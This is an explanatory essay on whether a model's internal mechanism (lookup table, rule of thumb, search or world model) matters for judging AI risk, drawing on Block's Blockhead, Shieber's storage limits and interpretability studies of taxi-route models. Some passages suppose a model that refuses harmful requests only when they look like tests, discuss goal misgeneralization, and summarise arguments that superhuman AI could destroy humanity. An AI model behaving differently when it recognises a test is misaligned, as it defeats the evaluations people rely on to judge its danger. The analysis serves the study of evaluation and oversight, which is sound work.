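# Does it matter for AI risk whether a model searches, memorizes or understands?

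## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Computer systems can reach the same answers by different methods. One may look them up in a stored list, another may follow rules of thumb, and a third may work each answer out. Philosophers have long argued over whether the method matters to intelligence, partly because of Blockhead, a machine Ned Block imagined in 1981 that converses sensibly by looking up its replies in a vast stored list. The method may also matter to AI risk, because companies and governments judge how dangerous an AI model is largely by testing it, and tests record only its answers. The question is whether anyone judging the danger also needs to know how the model reached them.

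### Four ways through a town

An imaginary town has 100 junctions in a ten-by-ten grid, with 180 stretches of road between neighboring junctions. A trip goes from one junction to another, so there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible trips. Four systems give directions, and as long as every road is open, all four give the same shortest route for every trip.

The first system has a *lookup table*, a stored list that pairs each input with its output. Somebody has written down one route for each trip, always going east–west first and then north–south, and the system looks up the route it needs. The list contains 66,000 moves.

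The second follows a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that works on some inputs but not others. The rule is to take, at each junction, an open street that leads nearer to the destination, preferring east–west streets. It requires a compass but no map, and it never fails on an intact grid.

The third has a map of the 180 roads and *searches* it. For each trip it generates candidate routes, compares their lengths and picks the shortest. If routes tie, it picks the one that goes east–west first. This method works for any map, so it is also a *general algorithm*, a compact procedure that gives the right output across a whole class of inputs.

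The fourth has a *world model*, an internal representation of how a domain works that lets it answer new questions about that domain. It gives the same directions as the others, but it can also work out which streets a flood would cut off or where a second fire station would help most. *Understanding*, in a modest working sense, means having such a model and using it flexibly across tasks.

The four have the same *competence* at giving directions, meaning that they reliably produce correct outputs, however they do it. (Linguists and philosophers often use "competence" for the knowledge behind the outputs, which does differ here.) They differ in *mechanism*, the internal process by which a system turns an input into an output. The four are pure cases, and real systems mix them. Even these cases overlap, since the third and fourth both have a map, though the third uses it for only one thing.

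Suppose the middle stretch of an east–west street is closed. The table still sends drivers down it on 500 of the 9,900 trips, and someone has to rewrite those 500 entries to fix this. A driver using the rule of thumb gets around the closure on 450 of those trips by turning north or south early. On the other 50, the start and destination are on the same street, on opposite sides of the closure. The driver gets stuck there because every open street leads away from the destination.

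The search system fails on none of the trips if somebody removes the road from its map, which takes one correction instead of 500. Without that correction, it fails on the same 500 trips as the table, because a better mechanism doesn't make up for missing information.

The fourth system reroutes just as well when given the same correction. It can also work out which houses an ambulance will now reach late, and which two roads to block to cut off a hospital in the corner of the grid. No one could have discovered the second ability from 9,900 perfect sets of directions.

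### What a language model is

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight or *parameter*. A large language model has billions of parameters or more and learns from huge amounts of text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) describes how it learns. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into three). The parameters start as random numbers. At each step, the model predicts the next token of a passage in its *training data*, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. After billions of steps, the model predicts well enough to write fluently.

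Developers then refine the model using selected examples and rewards for desirable outputs, a stage the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. After training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed, although the model can still adapt its answers to the user's input.

Developers choose the data and the objective, but nobody writes the mechanism. Training finds parameters that reduce the error, and those parameters might implement a lookup table, a rule of thumb or a map. "It only predicts the next token" therefore doesn't tell us which mechanism a model uses. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds the same ambiguity in the common complaint that these models merely stitch together sequences from their training data. The complaint is trivial as a description of the task, but it needs evidence as a claim about the algorithm.

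Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a real counterpart to the town in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks of the kind behind today's language models on taxi rides through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. Their street map had 4,580 junctions and so about 21 million possible trips. One model was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. On trips absent from its training data, it gave a valid route 99% of the time and the true shortest route 97% of the time, so it cannot have been a plain lookup table.

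The researchers then forced random detours on it. Valid routes fell to 69% when each move had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. A second, larger model had learned from 91 million random walks through the same streets. It also began at 99%, but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when each move had a 50% chance of a detour.

A taxi that keeps being forced off its route is *off-distribution* for the first model, meaning its situation is unlike those in the training data. An off-distribution input need not be difficult or look odd. It can be a detour that any cab driver would handle easily, with the same streets and tokens as before.

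### What a test measures

An *evaluation* is a test meant to show either what a model can do (its *capability*) or what it tends to do (its *propensity*). In the town example, being able to work out how to cut off the hospital is a capability, and a tendency to give the answer to anyone who asks is a propensity.

European regulators use both notions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out risk-management commitments for general-purpose AI (GPAI) which, according to the European Commission, apply only to the few providers of the most advanced models. It lists fourteen capabilities as possible sources of large-scale risk, including offensive hacking, long-range planning and evading human oversight. It also lists ten propensities, defined as "inclinations or tendencies", including making things up, disregarding the law and harmfully resisting changes to the model's goals.

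Propensities are harder to measure than capabilities, and the methods are new. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced tests for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in how well they performed tasks.

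More of a capability is normally better for the task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the work to further traits, therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. It also uses written instructions to push a model up or down a scale from −3 to +3. If instructions can do that, a measured propensity describes the model under the instructions it was given, and may differ under others.

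Capability scores can also understate or overstate what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it, so a model may score poorly only because the test failed to draw the capability out. A score can be too high because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data.

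### Looking inside

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network's outputs by the internal computations that cause them. As an input passes through the network, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A researcher can train a *probe*, a small separate program, to read a fact from these activations, such as which junction the taxi is at. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. Yetman explains that the network may still not use it, and that the probe may even have picked up something merely correlated with the fact. To show that the network uses the information, the researcher intervenes by changing the activations and checks whether the output changes to match the altered information.

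Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did both with the taxi model that had learned from random wanderings. From the activations, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the junctions they checked. To "teleport" the taxi, they picked two junctions, each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached one, they subtracted the activation pattern for that junction and added the pattern for the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the model's next move was correct for the new position. Adding the pattern of a random junction produced that move 8% of the time, and leaving the activations alone never did, so the model has an internal map and uses it to choose its moves.

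This overturned the verdict of Vafa and colleagues, who had reconstructed the map implied by the same model's routes, found impossible streets and flyovers in it, and concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real one. Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the model losing track of its position on long rides. Training rides typically began 9 moves from their destination, whereas trips in the reconstruction test were typically at least 32 moves long. Deep into a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the model's signal for its own position weakened and the patterns for other junctions interfered with it, so the model had a good map but misjudged where it was. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

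The same method could reliably read off only 12.7% of junctions from the model that had learned from shortest routes, though that model did have a working internal compass toward its destination. This makes it closer to the second system in the town, but only roughly. A compass alone would hardly find the shortest way through Manhattan 97% of the time, and an earlier probe by Vafa and colleagues, scored over all test examples instead of junction by junction, had read this model's position correctly in 91% of cases. Still, the two models both scored 99% on the ordinary test but differed a good deal inside, and the difference matched how they coped with detours.

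### Two meanings of "behavior"

"Only behavior matters" can mean two things. *Total behavior* is what a system would do on every possible input. *Observed behavior* is what people have seen it do on the inputs they tried.

When all the town's roads are open, a tester can check all 9,900 trips. But each of the 180 roads may be open or shut, so the town has 2<sup>180</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>54</sup>, and no one will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. A small sample can also miss the lookup table's mistakes. After the single closure described above, a tester who tries 20 random trips has a 35% chance of seeing none. Language models have far more possible inputs than the town has states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible passages of just 100 tokens.

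If "behavior" means total behavior, the claim is hard to resist, since two systems that would act alike in every possible situation would do the same harm. But testers can't use it, because nobody can observe total behavior. If "behavior" means observed behavior, the evidence exists, but the claim becomes a bold one, because it implies that a small sample is enough to judge risk, whatever produced it. The four systems in the town act alike on every ordinary trip but differently at the first barrier.

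So the dispute is about whether knowing the mechanism makes it safer to infer a model's behavior in untested cases from a sample of tested ones. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already asks providers to justify that inference by requiring "external validity", meaning that results must adequately represent a model's behavior outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", where test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

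Interpretability has the same problem, because researchers run probes and interventions on samples too. But it can give us a reason to expect that untested cases will go like the tested ones, or that they won't. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to fetch her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she gets home with them, she may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or made every right turn out of habit. If she fails, she may have had a perfect map but run into roadworks. We can't tell from one trip how she navigates, and what we should expect of her in another city depends on that.

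### Three practical questions

The three questions that follow do not depend on whether any such system is conscious or has moral status.

A perfect score on 9,900 trips is excellent evidence about those trips. How well it predicts performance beyond them seems to depend on how the model got its answers.

The question is what the model will do in new situations. The table sends drivers into the barrier, and the rule of thumb leaves them stuck in front of it. Both failures are easy to notice. A system that can get around any obstacle will reach the wrong destination if it has learned the wrong one. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

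Which safeguards and forecasts hold depends on how a system finds its routes. Suppose the town wants no system to give directions to a certain building. For the table, it is enough to delete the 99 routes that end there. That safeguard fails for a system with a map, which has no stored routes to delete and works them out from the roads. Forecasts of how easily a system could be used in the next town also differ, because the table would need a whole new list of routes, while the search system would need only a new map.

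## Blockhead: a machine that answers everything from a table

The town's table of 9,900 routes was small enough to write out by hand. Blockhead is the same kind of table, but for conversation. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy briefly described it in 1956, as Stuart Shieber notes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), but the full argument comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block wanted to show that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other has no intelligence. The difference would then have to lie in how they process information, a view he calls *psychologism*. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than average.

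### The definition Block attacks

Block argues against a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. One weakness of this definition is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

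So Block repairs the definition before he attacks it. He drops the judge and supposes that somebody can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion of intelligence, which he doubts but grants for the sake of argument. The system must be able to reply sensibly to anything the questioner might have typed, whether or not it was typed. Only the capacity is required, since an intelligent person may be paralyzed or have reasons to play dumb. On the resulting *neo-Turing Test conception*, intelligence is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks. This defines intelligence by all of a system's possible behavior, at least in conversation.

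The repaired version also avoids a common objection to behaviorism, the view that having a mental state is just a matter of how one behaves or would behave. The objection is that an actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any. It is much harder to imagine someone unintelligent who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever the topic or question, and Block designed his machine to be an example.

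### The string-searcher

Block starts with every sequence of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite because English has a finite number of words. He keeps only the sequences that read as a conversation in which one speaker always replies sensibly, and imagines a large, clever and well-funded team recording them all on tape. To give the machine a consistent personality, the team might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

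The questioner types sentence A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. A version that needs less storage, the tree-searcher, stores one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, so every conversation is a path down a branching tree. Both versions only match the conversation so far against stored text and copy out the next sentence.

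The argument runs as follows:

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every possible sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. The string-searcher has that capacity.
3. The string-searcher is not intelligent. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the conception is false, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

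Block's argument rules out intelligence only in a machine that answers from a table, and leaves open whether systems that work in other ways are intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to have psychological mechanisms quite different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that.

He also extends the idea beyond conversation. A Martian eye might work like a movie camera, passing on pictures in black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures can arrive in a given time, so programmers could in principle list every possible sequence, with a suitable movement for each. A robot with such a list for all its senses would act as a person would in every situation.

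### Borrowed intelligence

Block's main reason for calling the string-searcher unintelligent is that the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in that conversation and wrote it down. The machine differs from a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to the string-searcher, so the capacity to reply is the machine's own, even though Block credits the intelligence to the programmers.

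Block compares the machine with a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the answer, plays that answer on the first board, and so on, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones looks like a genius, but he read about the method in a comic book. Block uses the story to answer critics who accuse him of giving "intelligence" a new meaning. He says the ordinary concept already allows for a performance that misleads because it echoes someone else's intelligence.

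Block holds that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people programmed it, just as our intelligence is our own however much our parents contributed. He therefore doesn't think his argument rules out intelligence in every program.

Block adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, with no programmers at all. So borrowing from programmers can't be the whole explanation. Block also objects that the machine's processing is so elementary, though he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" it lacks. He thinks he doesn't have to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive even if we had no theory of life.

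*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a numerical score for intelligence, which Block did not. A table's score is the logarithm of the number of entries divided by the number of bits needed to store them, so a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) / (*m* × *b*). Adding entries increases the storage much faster than the logarithm, so the score falls toward zero. The town's table has 9,900 entries and takes about 132,000 bits, at two bits per move, which gives a score of about 0.0001. A rule of thumb that handled the same trips and fitted into 1,000 bits would score more than a hundred times higher. A Blockhead for 100-word conversations would score about 10<sup>−400</sup>.

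### Two attacks on the toaster

Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of a fault in its linguistic behavior, not because of its inner processes. On his account, the example supports a version of behaviorism. Following Wittgenstein, he adds that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

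A behaviorist who denies that the table is intelligent has to find a difference between its behavior and a person's. One candidate is that a table written last year contains nothing about this week's news. Block replies that a castaway like Robinson Crusoe would be no better informed and could still be intelligent. Another is that the table has nothing more to say when its strings run out. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. Critics may insist that people could go on forever if it weren't for boredom, limited memory and death. But Block points out that this claim is about a person's inner mechanisms, which a behaviorist can't appeal to.

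That reply protects his argument about the definition, but it is less help against a tester, because a long enough conversation will expose any particular table of this kind. A tester would want to know how long the conversation has to be.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, comes at the toaster from the other side and suggests that the table may be intelligent after all. Suppose that cognitive science succeeds and somebody writes a program of manageable size that models Aunt Bertha's mind. It runs in a loop: it reads a question, reacts to it using a store of knowledge, updates the store and reads the next question. McDermott shows how to turn this program into a table by purely mechanical rewriting, of the kind that software tools use to make programs run faster:

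1. Replace the instruction to read a question with a separate branch for every possible question.
2. Within each branch the question is now fixed, so work out the reaction in advance and store it as a fixed reply.
3. Do the same for the next question inside every branch, and stop when the branches cover an hour.

The original program may have stored the fact that Bertha's husband is Herb in one place. In the table, that fact is scattered over all the replies that depend on it. The behavior never changes during the conversion, and McDermott can find no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

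The missing boundary proves less than McDermott wants, since day and night differ even though no boundary separates them. The original program reasons during the conversation, whereas here all the reasoning happens beforehand, in the rewriting, and the finished table only replays the results. Block could say that the table is therefore still just echoing earlier reasoning. But McDermott does show that we can't judge how sophisticated a behavior is from the fact that it comes from a table, because a table can hold the output of any program that runs for a limited time, if there is room to store it.

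### How long a table could last

Block himself takes up the objection that there would never be enough room to store the table. He estimates that English has about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, which makes (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than there are particles in the universe. The tree-searcher needs fewer entries because only the questioner's 50 sentences branch, but it still needs 10<sup>750</sup> paths.

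Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. The neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if no one could build it. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible, because the tapes could fit inside a head if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible.

Block credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with another way out, which is to amend the definition so that a system must reply sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block says this concedes his point, since the amendment is a condition on the inner processing. He also finds the amendment ambiguous, because humans may not qualify if a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, and some version of his machine may qualify if a system only has to postpone that growth for long enough.

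Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that intelligence may require a condition on what happens inside. He argues that a conversation can still reveal whether a system meets that condition, because as the conversation gets longer, the table it requires soon becomes too large to fit in the universe. His 2007 calculation assumes one bit of storage in every cube of space one Planck length (about 10<sup>−35</sup> meters) on a side, because resolving anything smaller would take enough energy to create a black hole. The observable universe would then hold about 10<sup>184</sup> bits, which he rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>.

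English carries about 5 bits of information per word, as if each word were one of 32 equally likely choices. A conversation that carries *n* bits can therefore go about 2<sup>*n*</sup> ways, and a complete table needs an entry for each. The table would fill the universe once conversations reached about 670 bits, or 140 words, which lasts about 40 seconds at 200 words a minute.

Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) refines the estimate. A table the size of the universe would be useless even in a 40-second test, since a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. If a signal must be able to travel from the center of the machine to its edge and back during the test, the largest usable table has a radius of 13.5 light-seconds, and this limit doesn't depend on the age of the universe. All the results below assume 5 bits per word and 200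 words a minute.

| Machine | Storage density | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, ignoring signal time | 1 bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Radius of 13.5 light-seconds | 1 bit per Planck volume | 26.9 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 1 bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| Radius of one mile | 1 bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| Radius of one mile | 10<sup>12</sup> bits per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |
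| Radius of 9 light-seconds | 1 bit per Planck area of its surface | 18.0 seconds |

The surface limit comes from work in quantum gravity. Shieber says it holds however finely matter can be divided, which would mean that Block's tapes could not fit inside a head.

Changing the assumptions barely changes these times, because every second of speech multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds. If Shieber had underestimated the storage in the universe by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, the table would cover about 800 words of conversation, or four minutes.

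A system could pass a few short tests by luck, so Shieber adds a statistical argument. Testers draw *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the system handles at least three quarters of them sensibly. A system that can handle less than half of all possible conversations would score that well with a probability below *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A system that can handle half of all possible one-minute conversations is not a table, because even half of the table would be too big to fit in the universe.

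With some help from physics, we can therefore learn something about mechanism from observed behavior. But the inference needs a random sample of conversations, and it covers only the kinds of conversation sampled. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to topics that the system's makers have prepared. The transcript impresses outsiders but shows nothing about a general capacity. The calculation also rules out only one mechanism, the lookup table. *Understanding AI* (2024) grants that a human-like Blockhead is at best a logical possibility, but still holds that tests of behavior can never fully exclude a system that talks sensibly and understands nothing.

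### Real models and the hybrid machine

Other estimates of the table's size are larger than Shieber's because they include every sequence of words, however unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) describes a conversation of twenty remarks, ten words each, in Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words. Its table needs 850<sup>200</sup>, or 7.6 × 10<sup>585</sup>, entries. McDermott allows questions of up to 500 characters made mostly of common words and finds more than 10<sup>367</sup> possible questions. Over fifty exchanges, his tree has more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> nodes.

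A large language model might have 10<sup>12</sup> parameters. Evidence on memorization suggests that each can store about 3.6 bits, for a total of about 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or 450 gigabytes. By Shieber's method, a complete table of that size would cover eight words of conversation, or two and a half seconds. Even if the model could use all 16 bits in which software commonly stores a parameter, the table would cover only about a tenth of a second more.

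So no real model is a complete table of conversations, but a model may still contain partial tables. Yetman points out that a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12, and a model could have such a table for some questions and a working method for others.

Block himself described a machine of this kind. Real people misread sentences, get bored, ramble and complain about having to take the test. A machine that only had to do as well as most people could therefore use "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. Block concedes that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but thinks they may postpone it for long enough.

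McDermott objects that nobody has ever produced a short list of tricks that would fool a judge. The chatbots he knew in 2013 competed in five-minute interviews, and their makers recommended giving them zany personalities, but he still found them ridiculously easy to expose. It is also unclear what counts as a trick. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." A complete tree needs a separate subtree for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in a slot and retrieves it later needs only one. McDermott forbids such slots in a table because he thinks a programmer who adds them has started doing bad AI research.

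His complaint also explains why the hybrid is the realistic case. A trick that shrinks the table exploits some regularity, such as being able to swap one name for another without changing the rest of the conversation. With enough good tricks, the result looks less like a list and more like a general algorithm, with no sharp line between the two. The town's rule of thumb replaced 66,000 stored moves by exploiting the regularity of the grid, and it failed at the closed street, which broke that regularity.

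Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out a machine that combines tables with tricks. Such a machine might answer most of the questions testers think of asking but few others, and a tester who saw only good answers could not tell which questions it would fail on.

### A dangerous table

Suppose a capable agent would break into a hospital's computers if it got the chance. Someone uses McDermott's method to rewrite the agent's behavior for the next hour as a table, and connects the table to the same network. The table sends the same commands at the same moments, so the hospital suffers the same damage, even though on Block's view nothing in the table thinks and its score on the 2026 measure is practically zero.

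So showing that an AI system doesn't really think doesn't show that it is safe. But this table could never be built, because it wouldn't fit in the universe. A real system that could carry out such an attack against a wide range of defenses would have to produce its moves by a more compact method, and that method would determine what it did against a defense nobody had tried on it.

The table's contents also had to come from somewhere, in this case from the agent. Yudkowsky generalizes this point in an essay that is mainly about consciousness. The abbreviations in its title stand for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table". (In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences.) Whenever a philosopher proposes a table that talks like a human, Yudkowsky asks what produced such an improbable table. Even the town's table would be very unlikely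 to arise by chance. If dice had chosen each of its 66,000 moves from the four compass directions, the chance of getting exactly that list would be about 1 in 10<sup>39,700</sup>.

A table that matches a person's replies is far less likely still to arise by chance, so something must have selected it. Someone may have computed it from a description of a human brain, in which case the sense in its replies comes from that brain. Or someone may have generated tables at random and chosen a good one, in which case the sense comes from whatever did the choosing. If the philosopher insists that it was pure luck, the philosopher chose the table by stipulating the result. Yudkowsky compares the table to a cellphone, which produces speech about consciousness because a conscious person is on the line.

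He then uses this against people who assume that a powerful AI will be moral however its makers arrive at it. He thinks very few possible designs would behave in ways we would call moral, so anyone who predicts moral behavior should be able to say how the makers will find one of those designs in a huge space of alternatives. Otherwise, he writes, "the improbability is being pulled out of nowhere".

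This calls for an explanation but doesn't show that none exists. It also applies to predictions of bad character. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a post about artificial superintelligence, a fictional optimist calls ruthlessness "a very specific and strange thing to expect", given how humans and language models behave. A reader commented that optimists could argue that systems built on imitation of humans will keep human-like goals even as they become far more capable, which might explain where good character would come from.

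For language models, that is at least the kind of answer Yudkowsky asks for, because human writing contains a lot about what people consider decent. It also contains plenty about fraud and cruelty, so it can't by itself explain why a model would become decent. And a model might learn from it a general way of choosing well, or only a stock of cases in which people chose well. A model that learned either one would give the same answers as long as the questions resembled those cases.

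## The argument that only behavior matters

If a model that has learned to choose well and a model that has only stored good choices act alike in every possible situation, it is hard to see why anyone worried about harm should care which is which. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An AI system does harm only through what it does, such as the text it writes and the commands it sends.
2. Two systems with the same total behavior do the same things in every situation.
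3. They would therefore do the same harm.
4. So for anyone who knows a system's total behavior, facts about its mechanism add nothing to an estimate of the danger.

The first step sets aside harm to the system itself, which would matter only if the system had moral status. Otherwise, it seems right. Someone may trust a chatbot with a medical decision because they think it understands medicine, but the harm still comes through its advice. Blockhead isn't a counterexample either, because Block argued that his lookup table lacks intelligence and didn't claim that it is harmless.

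### Competence without consciousness

The best-known versions of the argument reject the idea that a machine must be conscious, or must really think, before it can be dangerous. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines giving someone a program and asking whether it threatens humanity. The person analyzes the code and predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the code also produces consciousness would not change that prediction, so Russell concludes that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

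Russell's claim that consciousness is irrelevant to predicting the disaster is weaker than the claim that only behavior matters. His analyst's prediction depends entirely on the program's mechanism, because the analyst makes it by reading the program and finding a plan in it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They describe intelligence as two abilities, predicting the world and steering it toward particular outcomes. A chess program steers toward winning whether or not it feels anything.

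*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online supplement to the book, answers the objection that language models only predict text. It gives the example of a physics student who asks a professor a question online. The professor thinks silently before answering, so predicting the answer means predicting those thoughts, which depend on what the professor knows and how the professor understands the question. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model that can predict a physicist's novel answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist.

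"Must" is logically too strong, because a lookup table could happen to contain the answer. But no table could hold the answers to every such question, so a model that regularly predicted them would need a more compact method. We can't infer from the argument which method that would be, or how well it would work outside physics.

They add that developers no longer train models only to predict. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts a model according to how well it does at a task, which adds steering. ChatGPT may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still steer toward another punchline, because its training discouraged swearing. They expect that even pure prediction would eventually have produced some steering, since a predictor of a complicated world needs internal parts that direct its attention to what matters. This forecast of danger also depends on a claim about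 mechanism.

Other people call a model "just" a pattern matcher or autocomplete and conclude that there is little to fear. Like the complaint about stitched-together text that Yetman discusses, these labels don't specify how the model works, so showing that it can't plan or can't solve unfamiliar problems requires separate evidence.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives an example of how little we learn about how a model works by calling it a next-token predictor. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is ordinary next-token prediction. Inside the model, they found features of the task laid out along helical curves in a six-dimensional space. The model rotates these curves to work out the answer.

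### From all behavior to some of it

A machine can therefore be dangerous without an inner life, and a dismissive label doesn't make it safe. But the argument's last step applies only to someone who knows how a system would behave in every situation, and no one knows that.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model never helps with cyberattacks, and a 50% chance that it refuses only when a request looks like a test. The assessor asks for help with a cyberattack 1,000 times, and every request looks like a test. The model refuses them all. This result would be expected under both hypotheses, so each still has a 50% chance, and another 1,000 refusals of such requests wouldn't change that.

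Evidence about the mechanism could help distinguish the two hypotheses. A researcher might find an internal signal that tracks whether a request looks like a test, suppress it, and see the refusals disappear. That would make the second hypothesis, that the model refuses because the requests look like tests, much more likely. A real assessor would learn a lot about the danger from this experiment, though someone who already knew the model's total behavior would learn nothing.

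A defender of the argument can say that the assessor should write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, which would separate the two hypotheses by behavior alone. But writing such tests only makes sense if the assessor already suspects that the refusals depend on the model recognizing a test, and that is a suspicion about how the model produces its refusals.

### Systems that change

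Even total behavior leaves something out if it describes a system at only one moment, because developers keep training their models.

Two machines can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same training. Suppose each takes a whole number from 1 to 100 and returns it unchanged. The first stores 100 separate answers, while the second multiplies its input by a stored number, which is 1. Both are then trained to return 2 when given 1, and one training step moves that answer a tenth of the way, to 1.1. The first machine still returns 50 for 50, but the second returns 55 because its multiplier is now 1.1. The step has changed one answer in the first machine and all 100 in the second. A developer who trains a model to refuse a few hundred dangerous requests would want to know which machine the model resembles.

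*Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the system can observe.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent exactly, using a causal graph with two layers. One layer contains events, such as which way a mouse runs, where it ends up and whether it gets cheese. The other contains the rules behind those events, such as how slippery the floor is, where the cheese tends to be and what policy the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one rule at a time and checks whether the policy changes in response. If the mouse learns to run the other way when the cheese moves, the graph gets an arrow from the rule about cheese to the mouse's policy, and that arrow identifies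 the mouse as an agent.

The definition excludes a thermostat on its own. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly. The finished policy is fixed and generally isn't an agent, but the training process is, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy.

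A complete policy is roughly a system's total behavior at one moment. Two systems can therefore match in all their present behavior but differ in how that behavior would change, and under this definition, whether a system is an agent can depend on that difference.

The behavior-only argument becomes valid again if every possible training update counts as another input. Two systems then have the same total behavior only if they would also behave the same after any further training. But this makes total behavior even harder to test fully, because a tester would also have to try every possible course of training.

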